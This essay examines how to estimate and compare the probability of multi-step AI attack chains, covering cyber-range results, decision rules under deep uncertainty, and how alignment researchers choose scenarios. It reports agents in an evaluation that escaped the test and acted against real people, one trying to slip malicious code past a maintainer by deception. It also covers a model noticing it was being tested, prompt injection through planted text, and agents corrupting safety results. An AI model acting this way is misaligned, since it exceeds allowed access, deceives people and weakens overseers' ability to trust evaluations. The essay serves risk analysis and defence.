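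An analyst who extrapolates from short tasks at a constant failure rate will therefore make long attacks look far too unlikely, by a factor of more than 10,000 in the 20-hour row. How much to correct is less clear, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, each doing better for seven models, but disagree widely about very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the longest task an agent can do with 99% reliability is twenty times as long on METR's curve as on Hamilton's.

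The reason the rate falls is also unclear. Hamilton suggests that agents recover from errors as they go, and that humans do this better. But the rate would also fall if agents never recovered, provided that each agent could do some tasks and not others. An agent would fail early on the tasks it couldn't do, leaving mostly tasks it could do, as in the earlier example of skilled and unskilled attackers. Hamilton adds that longer tasks in METR's data are usually also harder, so the data can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

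Neither version of the model accounts for a bottleneck. For a given average, a falling failure rate means more early failures and more completed runs, but the results on "The Last Ones" show a slight tendency in the opposite direction. A smooth curve fitted to many different tasks can be accurate on average and still be wrong about one attack with a very hard step in the middle.

### Networks with better defences

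In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes results from a much harder range, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

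Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still high for a long attack on a hardened network. Nobody could have estimated the success rate by multiplying step probabilities, because nobody had listed the steps. The models found their own routes, as one model had in AISI's test of its own cloud platform.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's main limitations. The machines ran automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with some Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, which removed an early part of the chain. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

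*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added AI agents as live defenders. Without them, attacking agents succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the range. When Claude Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, the attacker took over none of its 15 machines. On a company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of machines lost by 45%, but didn't stop the attack. Every successful move between machines relied on login credentials, so using credentials may be a step that many attacks share and that a defender could watch. These experiments date from April, before OpenAI released the models that solved Zero Energy, so they don't show how well such a defender would do against a newer attacker.

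### How long an estimate stays valid

Small gains at each step add up to large gains over a long chain.

| Probability of passing each step | 5 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 72% |

A long attack chain can look safe until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A rise in the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.98 would be hard to notice by testing any one step. In 100 runs, an evaluator would expect five failures before the rise and two after, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 32 steps, the same rise increases the attack's chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. The change can be just as abrupt when one step is a bottleneck, since the whole chain may then depend on whether the next model can pass that step.

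AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how fast this happens. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If an agent's failure rate is constant and its half-life doubles, its new success rate on a given task is the square root of the old one. The table applies this rule, with a doubling time of 4.7 months, to an attack that succeeds 1% of the time today.

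| | Today | After 4.7 months | After 9.4 months | After 14.1 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1% | 10% | 32% | 56% |
| Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) | 1% | 5% | 13% | 27% |

Even in the slower row, the estimate is too low by a factor of five before the second quarterly review. AISI stresses that its trend is neither a law nor a forecast, and the trend is based on self-contained tasks rather than whole attacks. These tasks have also become too easy to measure the newest models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt.

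An estimate can become obsolete even without a new release. The increase from 3 finishes to 6 on "The Last Ones" came from a later version of the same model. An estimate may also assume that only a few attackers have access to a capable model. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Once a model has been released for download, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

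After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The probability of an attack chain that depends on AI capability is hard to interpret unless the analyst also records the assumed model, the attacker's budget, and when the estimate was last checked.

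### When agents left the test

AISI let agents on one evaluation use the open internet to download tools, a risk it had considered acceptable with earlier models. In its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, AISI admitted that it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as the models improved. In 10 of the evaluation's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

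Nine of the ten runs were with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models did not do this in any of their combined 44 runs.

These counts can't be turned into a probability for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The runs also weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online, so one run could make misconduct in later runs more likely. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

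In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, which broke the chain. In another case, a member of the public grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team also noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. According to AISI, several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

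A single refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. Even if they turned away 95% of such attempts, an agent that approached 20 projects would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. AISI paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, and was ready to resume most of them. The internet controls and monitoring can stop an agent before it reaches anyone outside, so the outcome no longer depends entirely on a stranger noticing that something is wrong.

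## Choosing what to defend when the probabilities are unknown

A security team can count how often attackers pass each step only if it can stage the attack, which it cannot do for many AI scenarios. The team must still choose a defence. Several decision rules work without exact probabilities, but they can recommend different defences for the same threat.

### When uncertainty is deep

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure. An insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down, but can estimate roughly how many will from past records. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with similar ones. People still express their opinions about such cases as odds, so a figure like "one in ten" could describe either kind.

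Deep uncertainty, as Lempert and colleagues define it, is broader, because people may also disagree about the model or about how to value the outcomes. Three versions of the data-leak example show the difference:

- The company has run the attack 10,000 times on its own agent, and 240 attempts succeeded. This is a known risk of 2.4%.
- The company has run few tests, but its analysts agree that the chain probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%. The range is wide, but everyone can calculate the same 10% average and act on it.
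- One analyst expects a single attempt, another expects repeated attempts, and a third thinks the list of steps is wrong. They share no distribution to average, so the uncertainty is deep.

Asking more experts may not resolve the third case. Lempert and colleagues observe that in disputes such as climate policy, people tend to choose probabilities that support the position they already prefer.

Attackers and defenders also learn. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) argues that nobody can fully predict the behaviour of people who learn, because it depends on discoveries they haven't made yet. Jackson and colleagues describe a fast change of this kind. In early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with heavy human direction. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage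 campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. A model based on the first case would have greatly overestimated the human involvement the second required.

Defenders still have to decide when data are lacking, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed the shuttle, though they too had no large statistical trials. Risk managers often have to work with rough, contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement.

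### How ranges combine in a chain

Suppose analysts agree on the five steps of an attack chain but can say only that each step's conditional probability is between 0.3 and 0.8. The probability of the whole chain is then between 0.3⁵ and 0.8⁵, or 0.24% and 33%, a 135-fold range.

Measuring one step narrows this range only partly. If tests showed that one step had a probability of exactly 0.5, the chain probability could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 20%. The midpoint of the original range, 16.5%, isn't a best estimate, because five steps at their own midpoint of 0.55 give a chain probability of only 5%.

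Such ranges often overlap too much to rank two chains. A three-step chain with the same limits on each step has a probability between 2.7% and 51%, so it could be more or less likely than the five-step chain. But if two chains share steps, the unknown probabilities may cancel out when the chains are compared. The email and image versions of the data leak differ only in how the data gets out. Sending it by email works 50% of the time, and sending it through an image address works 30% of the time. The email chain is therefore about 1.7 times as likely as the image chain, whatever the probabilities of the other four steps.

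A wide range can also be enough to justify a defence. If a leak costs $1 million, a $2,000 measure that completely blocks the chain is worth buying whenever the chain probability is above 0.2%. Every value in the range from 0.24% to 33% is above this threshold.

### Allowing for a mistaken model

These ranges assume that the list of steps is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

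P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 2.4% estimate for the data leak rests on a wrong model. If it does, suppose the risk is 20%. The total risk is then 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 4.2%. Almost half of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a mistake in an argument by considering its theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations separately. If the team gave the theory a 98% chance of being adequate, the model a 93% chance given an adequate theory, and the calculations a 99% chance given that both were adequate, the whole argument would have about a 90% chance of being sound. A model can fail even when the theory is good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion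 of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

The 20% is harder to justify. Ord and colleagues call the risk under a flawed argument the most difficult term to estimate. In the data-leak example, it could come from a rival model, such as the earlier calculation in which an outsider who retries the first four steps succeeds 22.5% of the time. It could also come from the team's record, if the team had checked how often attacks it rated at about 2% succeeded. If neither source is available, the team can report a range. With a 10% chance that the model is wrong, the total must be between 2.2% and 12.2%, however high or low the risk is in that case. A team that has already included retries in its main estimate shouldn't use them again to justify the allowance.

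A wrong model can also make a risk look too high. Ord and colleagues reply that they are concerned with extremely low estimates, which almost any correction would raise. That reply is weaker for an estimate of 2.4%. If half of the possible mistakes meant that the attack couldn't work and the other half meant a 20% risk, the overall risk would be 3.2%.

The allowance matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. If the team had calculated a chain probability of one in a million, the same allowance would raise it to 2%, and nearly all of that would come from the second term. One safety analysis for a particle collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument.

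Tegmark and Bostrom later found a flaw in this analysis: the Earth's survival isn't evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument doesn't mean the danger is large. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, since two that each have a 10% chance of being wrong have only a 1% chance of both being wrong.

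### Most estimates can be below the average

The 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimates how likely out-of-control AI is to cause a catastrophe if anyone builds artificial general intelligence. It uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who were asked about six steps similar to Carlsmith's premises, and treats each step's probability as uncertain instead of using a single figure. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%.

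Each of the essay's 5,000 simulations then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. Low results reduce it much more than they reduce an ordinary average.

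The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes mostly from the choice of average. When the steps are sampled independently, the ordinary average of the products should be close to the product of the averages, and the essay puts it at around 15%. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 30% or 0.1%. The ordinary average is 15% and the geometric mean is 1.7%. A company that would lose $1 million if the harm occurred should expect to lose about $150,000, which matches the ordinary average.

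The ordinary average is the right figure for deciding how much a defence is worth. The median describes a typical result, so a budget based on it leaves out the few cases that contain most of the expected harm. The spread is still useful because it shows how much the team could gain by finding out which case it is in. The essay recommends spending more on finding this out and preparing different plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world.

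Another objection is that the simulations combine answers from different people as if the steps were unrelated. The essay concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose one person in ten gives a very low answer at each step. If the simulation samples each step independently, 47% of the six-step products will include at least one such answer. If the same people gave all the low answers, and the simulation kept each person's answers together, only 10% would. The finding that most results are low may therefore depend heavily on the sampling method.

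The results also describe opinions, so half of a survey's simulated products falling below 3% doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the true risk is that low. The same respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. This could be higher than 18.7% because their beliefs about the steps are related, or because people tend to give lower totals when a question has many stages.

### Six decision rules

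Suppose a company expects one attacker and a leak would cost it $1 million. Its analysts disagree about what the attacker will do:

- try the data-leak chain once, with a 2.4% chance of success
- retry its steps, with a 22.5% chance
- bribe an employee to copy the data, with a 30% chance.

The company can do nothing, spend $50,000 to stop all leaks through the AI agent, or spend $150,000 on monitoring that stops three-quarters of leaks by any route. The table shows the expected cost, including the defence, in thousands of dollars.

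| Defence | One attempt | Retries | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 225 | 300 |
| Secure the agent | 50 | 50 | 350 |
| Monitor all access | 156 | 206 | 225 |

In the formulas below, L(d, s) is the cost of defence d against attacker s.

#### Expected loss

Choose the defence with the lowest average cost:

minimise over d: sum over s of P(s) × L(d, s)

If the three attackers have probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, doing nothing costs $57,900 on average and securing the agent costs $65,000, so under the rule, doing nothing is the better choice. The rule's strength is using all the available information about likelihood. The standard objection is that nobody may have the probabilities it requires. Moving five percentage points from "one attempt" to "retries" raises the average cost of doing nothing to about $68,000, which makes securing the agent the better choice.

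#### Worst case

Choose the defence whose worst outcome is least bad:

minimise over d: maximum over s of L(d, s)

The worst-case cost is $300,000 with no defence, $350,000 with a secured agent and $225,000 with monitoring, so under the worst-case rule the company should monitor. This guarantees a cost of at most $225,000 without using any probabilities, provided that the table covers every possible attacker. *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (Sniedovich, 2011) explains that the rule treats nature as an opponent who always picks the worst case after seeing the decision. That assumption is more reasonable for a well-informed attacker who can see the defences, although the usual objection is that it makes the rule too cautious.

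#### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what a defence costs and what the best defence would have cost against the same attacker:

R(d, s) = L(d, s) − minimum over all defences d′ of L(d′, s)

One rule is to choose the defence with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could cost beyond the best option. That figure is $175,000 for doing nothing, $156,000 for monitoring and $125,000 for securing the agent, so securing the agent is the choice under this rule. The rule focuses on losses that a different choice could have avoided, and Lempert and colleagues note that it suits people who want a decision that won't look foolish later.

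The objection is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose the company could also spend $150,000 on staff checks that stop 90% of bribes but have no effect on the agent. The checks would have a maximum regret of $325,000, so the rule would reject them. But their total cost in the bribe case would be only $180,000, which would raise the maximum regret of securing the agent to $170,000. The rule would then recommend monitoring, even though the costs of the original three options hadn't changed.

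#### Robust optimisation over a set of probabilities

Choose the defence with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable probabilities in an agreed set, Q:

minimise over d: maximum over P in Q of the sum over s of P(s) × L(d, s)

Suppose the analysts agree only that the chance of retries is at most 40% and the chance of a bribe is at most 20%. The highest expected cost is then about $160,000 with no defence, $110,000 with a secured agent and $190,000 with monitoring. Under the rule, they would secure the agent. The rule is close to the robust approach that Brown and Cox recommended for terrorism.

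This rule uses partial knowledge without claiming exact probabilities. If the set of probability distributions it considers contains only one, it is the same as the expected-loss rule, and if the set contains every distribution, it is the same as the worst-case rule. The main objection is that someone has to set the limits of the set, and the recommendation may depend on them. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how far the probabilities would have to move before the conclusion changed.

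#### Robust decision making

The method of Lempert and colleagues is a procedure rather than a single formula:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertain factors, the ways in which these could interact, and the measures of success that different people care about.
2. Use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one possible future with one strategy.
3. Look for a strategy with low regret across most of the futures and measures.
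4. Search for futures in which that strategy does badly, revise it and repeat.

Revised strategies are often adaptive. In the example, the search would show that securing the agent does badly against a bribe, so the company could secure the agent now and add monitoring if it learned that outsiders were approaching employees. If that warning came in time, the cost of the bribe case would fall from $350,000 to $275,000, and the strategy's maximum regret would fall from $125,000 to $50,000.

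Robust decision making helps people who disagree about the future agree on what to do now and see when the plan would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The objection is that robust decision making takes a lot of work and may not give a single answer. Lempert and colleagues accept that few strategies do well in every future, so people still have to judge which failures matter most.

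#### Info-gap

Info-gap starts with a best estimate and a result that the company must achieve. It then asks how wrong the estimate could be before a defence missed that requirement:

robustness of d = largest α for which L(d, u) ≤ limit for every u within α of the best estimate

Here u stands for the uncertain step probabilities. Suppose the company considers only the single-attempt chain and needs to keep its expected cost below $100,000. With no defence, the expected cost is $24,000 if the estimates are right, and it stays below the limit until every step is 33% more likely than estimated. A $30,000 filter that halves the chance of the agent following planted text raises the expected cost to $42,000 if the estimates are right, but keeps it below the limit until every step is 42% more likely than estimated. Under info-gap, the filter is the better choice because the company can tolerate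 larger errors.

The recommendation depends on the requirement. If the limit were $40,000, the filter would fail to meet it even with perfect estimates, while having no defence would still meet it with errors of up to about 11%. Ben-Haim considers this a strength, because the best choice should depend on what the decision maker needs. The rule also works without knowing how large the errors could be.

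Critics object that info-gap searches only outwards from the best estimate. *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* argues that this makes it unsuitable for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be badly wrong. A choice of defences that tolerates errors of 42% could still fail if the true probabilities are several times the estimates.

Sniedovich also proves that info-gap is a form of the worst-case rule, contrary to Ben-Haim's claim. The proof assigns each combination of a defence and an α the value α if every case within distance α meets the requirement, and minus infinity if any case doesn't. The combination with the best worst-case value is then the info-gap answer. Info-gap can still disagree with a worst-case analysis of a fixed list of attackers, because it measures how large the set of cases can become before the requirement fails.

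### Does the worst story always win?

Critics say that worst-case rules give the most influence to whoever imagines the worst story. In the example, suppose someone suggests that an attacker could take over the monitoring software and use it to steal everything. Monitoring would then cost $1.15 million in the worst case, and the rule would favor doing nothing instead, whether the attack had a 30% chance of happening or a one-in-a-billion chance.

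If a disaster that no defence could prevent might cost the company $10 million, each defence would only add its own price to the worst case. Under the rule, the company would again do nothing, because that is cheapest.

Minimax regret handles the unpreventable disaster better because it compares each defence with the best achievable result. It would still recommend securing the agent. But Lempert and colleagues cite objections by Leonard Savage, who developed the rule, that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that participants can manipulate it by lying about how seriously they take different futures.

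One reply is to restrict which scenarios count. Lempert and colleagues call a future plausible if no available information refutes it, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. This test is sensible for finding a plan's weaknesses, but it is too loose when a single scenario can determine the choice, because nobody can refute every elaborate attack.

A better reply is to limit the story's weight as well. If the analysts agree that the monitoring software has at most a 1% chance of being the attacker's way in, the story can raise the expected cost of monitoring by only about $10,000. Whoever proposed the story would have to give evidence for a higher limit. Analysts can also look for equally bad stories about the other defences. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but with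 no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out.

Expected loss has a version of the same problem. Someone can claim a loss so large that it outweighs everything else even at a tiny probability, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection about tiny probabilities, but people who disagree about the probabilities still need a way to choose what to defend.

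### Applying these methods to AI

AI developers already use rules that don't require a probability for every step. Jackson and colleagues (2026) review company safety frameworks, many of which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability. For example, one threshold set by the AI company Magic is reached when a model makes breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Such a threshold resembles the warning signs in an adaptive strategy, because the company decides in advance how to respond if tests show that a model has reached the threshold.

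Jackson and colleagues object that many of these thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence about real attacks. They propose Bayesian networks that would combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, and illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing.

A single network still represents only one account of how the factors affect each other, and analysts often disagree about that. They could build several networks and calculate the cost of each defence under all of them. In the company's example, a network that left out bribery would make securing the agent look safe, while one that included it would show a possible cost of $350,000.

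## How alignment researchers can decide which scenarios to work on

A company can use the decision rules above to compare defences for scenarios it has already listed. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, must first choose which scenarios to study. They can think of far more scenarios than they can study, since studying one properly may take a year. People who make such choices mostly follow one of four approaches.

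### Ranking by expected loss

SaferAI estimates risk by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. A team that follows this approach works where it can reduce that risk most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues for using numbers because experts who publish specific figures can see exactly where they disagree, and because a company that never estimates a risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

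The best objection to ranking scenarios by expected loss is that the estimates are least reliable for the scenarios that worry alignment researchers most. SaferAI's scenarios are cyberattacks by people, and there are records of similar attacks, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems sabotaging research. If analysts can defend both 0.01% and 1% as the probability of such sabotage, its expected loss could vary a hundredfold, enough to put it at the top or bottom of the list.

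### Removing the assumption

Another approach is to fix every vulnerability the team finds, without estimating how likely an attacker is to use it. Its supporters call the underlying attitude the "security mindset". *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes this as a habit of noticing how things can be made to fail. In Schneier's example, a student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could do the same. The example illustrates noticing a weakness. Whether the dealership should change its procedure is a separate question, which depends on things like its insurance.

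Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. "Ordinary paranoia" means imagining attacks, judging how likely they are and blocking them. The deeper skill is to redesign the system so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions. For example, a paranoid programmer might encrypt a file of passwords and hide the key. Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because an attacker who has found two of them can probably read the whole disk. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one. The system then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

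Yudkowsky applies this to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. Instead of guessing how fast it could improve, its designers should make it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it.

One argument for fixing flaws without scoring them is that apparently harmless flaws can combine. According to MIRI, the developers of the operating system OpenBSD treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. The code checked the end of a range of data but not the start, which was usually harmless. A second bug seemed unreachable because it required one number to be both below one limit and above another. A team that scored each bug separately could have ignored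 both, but an attacker who chose an extreme start for the range could make the arithmetic overflow so that both comparisons came out true, and crash the machine remotely.

The approach is hard to follow with limited staff. When a character in the dialogue asks whether to guard against weak passwords or an obscure memory error, the answer is "You have to do both," but a team that can make only one fix still has to choose. Nobody knows how to remove the assumptions behind many AI risks, whereas designers already knew how to hash passwords. Touzet and colleagues say that the opacity of current AI systems is an obstacle to such guarantees. In the five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, companies combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. AI developers could likewise try hardest to remove assumptions where a failure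 would be catastrophic.

### Waiting for a capability threshold

The company safety frameworks described earlier call for stronger safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. But risk depends on more than capability. Two models with the same test score may pose very different risks if only one can reach the company's internal systems. A threshold also doesn't help researchers decide which of several scenarios to study first once a model has crossed it.

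Test results may also mislead if a model recognises the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The model did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as shutdown.

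Some companies now supplement thresholds with scenarios. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes specific pathways through which Mythos Preview could cause harm. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Readers can use this to compare models, but "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million, and the difference matters when the harm is large.

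### Importance, tractability and neglect

Grantmakers in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of doing good that achieve the most with limited resources, often rank problems by three factors. Importance is how much harm a solution would prevent, tractability is how much progress extra work would bring, and neglectedness is how few people already work on the problem. For a research team, the three combine as follows:

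Value of one more researcher = expected loss × share of the risk removed per 1% more effort × percentage increase in effort from one researcher

Suppose 50 people work on preventing the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and five work on preventing the corruption of safety research. The expected loss is 1 from theft and 0.5 from research corruption, and in both fields 1% more effort removes 0.2% of that loss. One more researcher increases the effort on theft by 2%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.004. On research corruption, one more researcher increases the effort by 20%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.02. An additional researcher therefore reduces the expected loss five times as much by working on research corruption, even though it is the smaller risk.

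The main weakness is the assumption that progress is smooth. A half-finished barrier may stop nobody, so the first four researchers might achieve nothing and the fifth might complete the solution. A field may also be neglected because people tried it and found no way forward, in which case its tractability should be low, but outsiders may not know that.

### Movie-plot threats

All four approaches can go wrong if the scenarios are too specific. Schneier defines a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario" in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009). He had warned in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that defending against such a plot works only if the defender guesses right. If a government spends billions protecting subways and terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Even a good defence of the subways may move the attack elsewhere. Schneier prefers spending on investigation,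 intelligence and emergency response, which help whatever the terrorists plan.

Schneier attributes the success of the 11 September 2001 attacks to poor coordination within the FBI and some luck on the attackers' part, rather than to a failure of imagination, as some people did. He argues that more imagination produces more movie-plot scenarios and exaggerated fears. A five-step story about an AI agent can also exaggerate fears, because vivid details make a chain of events seem more likely.

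The RAND paper *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) offers a way to deal with unusual scenarios without pursuing every one. Planners first ask whether a new threat is a "niche threat" that existing security work can handle. For example, if a company already limits where its AI agent can send data, a new trick for hiding data in an image address may need no separate programme. Planners then rank the remaining threats by how easily attackers could carry them out.

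Ease of execution doesn't measure damage, so a team still has to compare the harms. An attack can also become easier or harder quickly as AI improves. But the paper answers Schneier's warning by learning from detailed plots without building a separate defence against each one. In discussing policymakers' use of fiction to anticipate the effects of AI, Brookings (2020) similarly recommends building existing threats and expert contributions into the scenarios. A team that finds a step common to many plots doesn't have to guess which plot an attacker will choose.

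### A procedure for comparing chains

A team can combine the useful parts of these approaches in seven steps:

1. Write down the chain and the other paths to the same harm.
2. Mark the steps that someone has already demonstrated.
3. Find the bottleneck.
4. Ask whether the bottleneck is a hard barrier or only friction.
5. Look for steps that several chains share.
6. Estimate a range for each scenario's probability and compare possible fixes.
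7. Record the events that would reopen the rating.

Suppose an AI company uses agents to run safety experiments. The team has written down two paths to each of two harms. All the probabilities are invented.

| Path | Harm | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | An outsider takes over an agent, obtains a credential for other teams' experiments, alters a safety result, gets it past review, and the company relies on it | 0.4% |
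| B | An agent's training leads it to alter its own experiment, the result passes review, and the company relies on it | 0.1% |
| C | An outsider takes over an agent, obtains a credential for the weight store, and gets the weights out | 0.8% |
| D | An employee takes a bribe and gets the weights out | 0.2% |

Paths A and B add up to a 0.5% chance of corrupted research, and C and D to a 1% chance of weight theft.

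The second step is to mark which attack steps someone has demonstrated. Like the question about exploitation in SSVC, this requires evidence but no probability. Researchers have already taken over agents with planted text. When AISI tested its own research platform, a model reached other users' data, so the team shouldn't treat the credential step as impossible either. If nobody has demonstrated a step, the reason may be that nobody has tried it.

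### Finding the bottleneck

A measure from reliability engineering, named after the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum, shows how much each step matters. The Birnbaum importance of step i is:

I(i) = P(harm if step i always succeeds) − P(harm if step i never succeeds)

In a single chain, the harm can't happen if any step fails, so the second term is zero. A step's importance is then P/pᵢ, the probability of the chain divided by the probability of that step. The table applies this to path A.

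| Step | Conditional probability | Failures at this step in 1,000 attempts | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over an agent, with retries | 80% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Obtain a credential | 10% | 720 | 4.0% |
| Alter a safety result | 50% | 40 | 0.8% |
| Get it past review | 20% | 32 | 2.0% |
| Have the company rely on it | 50% | 4 | 0.8% |

The credential step is the bottleneck. If attackers learned to pass it every time, the probability of path A would rise from 0.4% to 4%. If they learned to take over agents every time, it would rise only to 0.5%. The credential step is therefore the one to watch most closely, because the low estimate for the whole chain depends on it.

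The step with the highest Birnbaum importance isn't necessarily the best one to fix. Birnbaum importance measures how much the chain probability changes when one step's probability changes by a given number of percentage points and the others stay constant. Lowering the credential step from 10% to 5% removes 0.2 percentage points from the chain probability, while lowering the takeover step by the same five points removes only 0.025. But halving any step's probability halves the chain probability, so if the team could easily halve the takeover step's probability, that would help as much as halving the credential step's.

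A step's importance also depends on which paths the team includes. In the data-leak example, an outsider could use a five-step chain with a 2.4% chance of success or steal a password with a 10% chance. Stealing the password has an importance of 97.6%, because an outsider who always succeeded at it would always get access. Getting the agent to follow planted text has an importance of only 5.4%.

### Friction and hard barriers

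The 10% estimate for obtaining a credential may depend on how patient the attacker is. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) distinguishes friction, which makes an attack tedious, from hard barriers, which hold however long the attacker keeps trying. Its examples of friction include rate limits, unusual network ports, extra machines to pass through and login codes sent by text message. Its preferred controls include credentials tied to particular hardware, tokens that expire, and network connections that don't exist.

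Suppose each search for a credential has an independent 1% chance of success. A person who gives up after ten tries succeeds 9.6% of the time, which is roughly the estimate in the table. An AI agent that makes 500 tries succeeds 99.3% of the time, which raises the probability of path A to about 4%. If the company stores no usable credentials where the agent can search, extra tries don't increase the chance of success.

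In one of Anthropic's tests, friction turned out to be even weaker than it looked. Mythos Preview built an attack on file-server software in the FreeBSD operating system. The attack required an identifier and the machine's start time, which could have taken up to about four billion attempts to guess. But the server sent the identifier and a close estimate of the start time to anyone who made a particular request, so the model needed only a few guesses.

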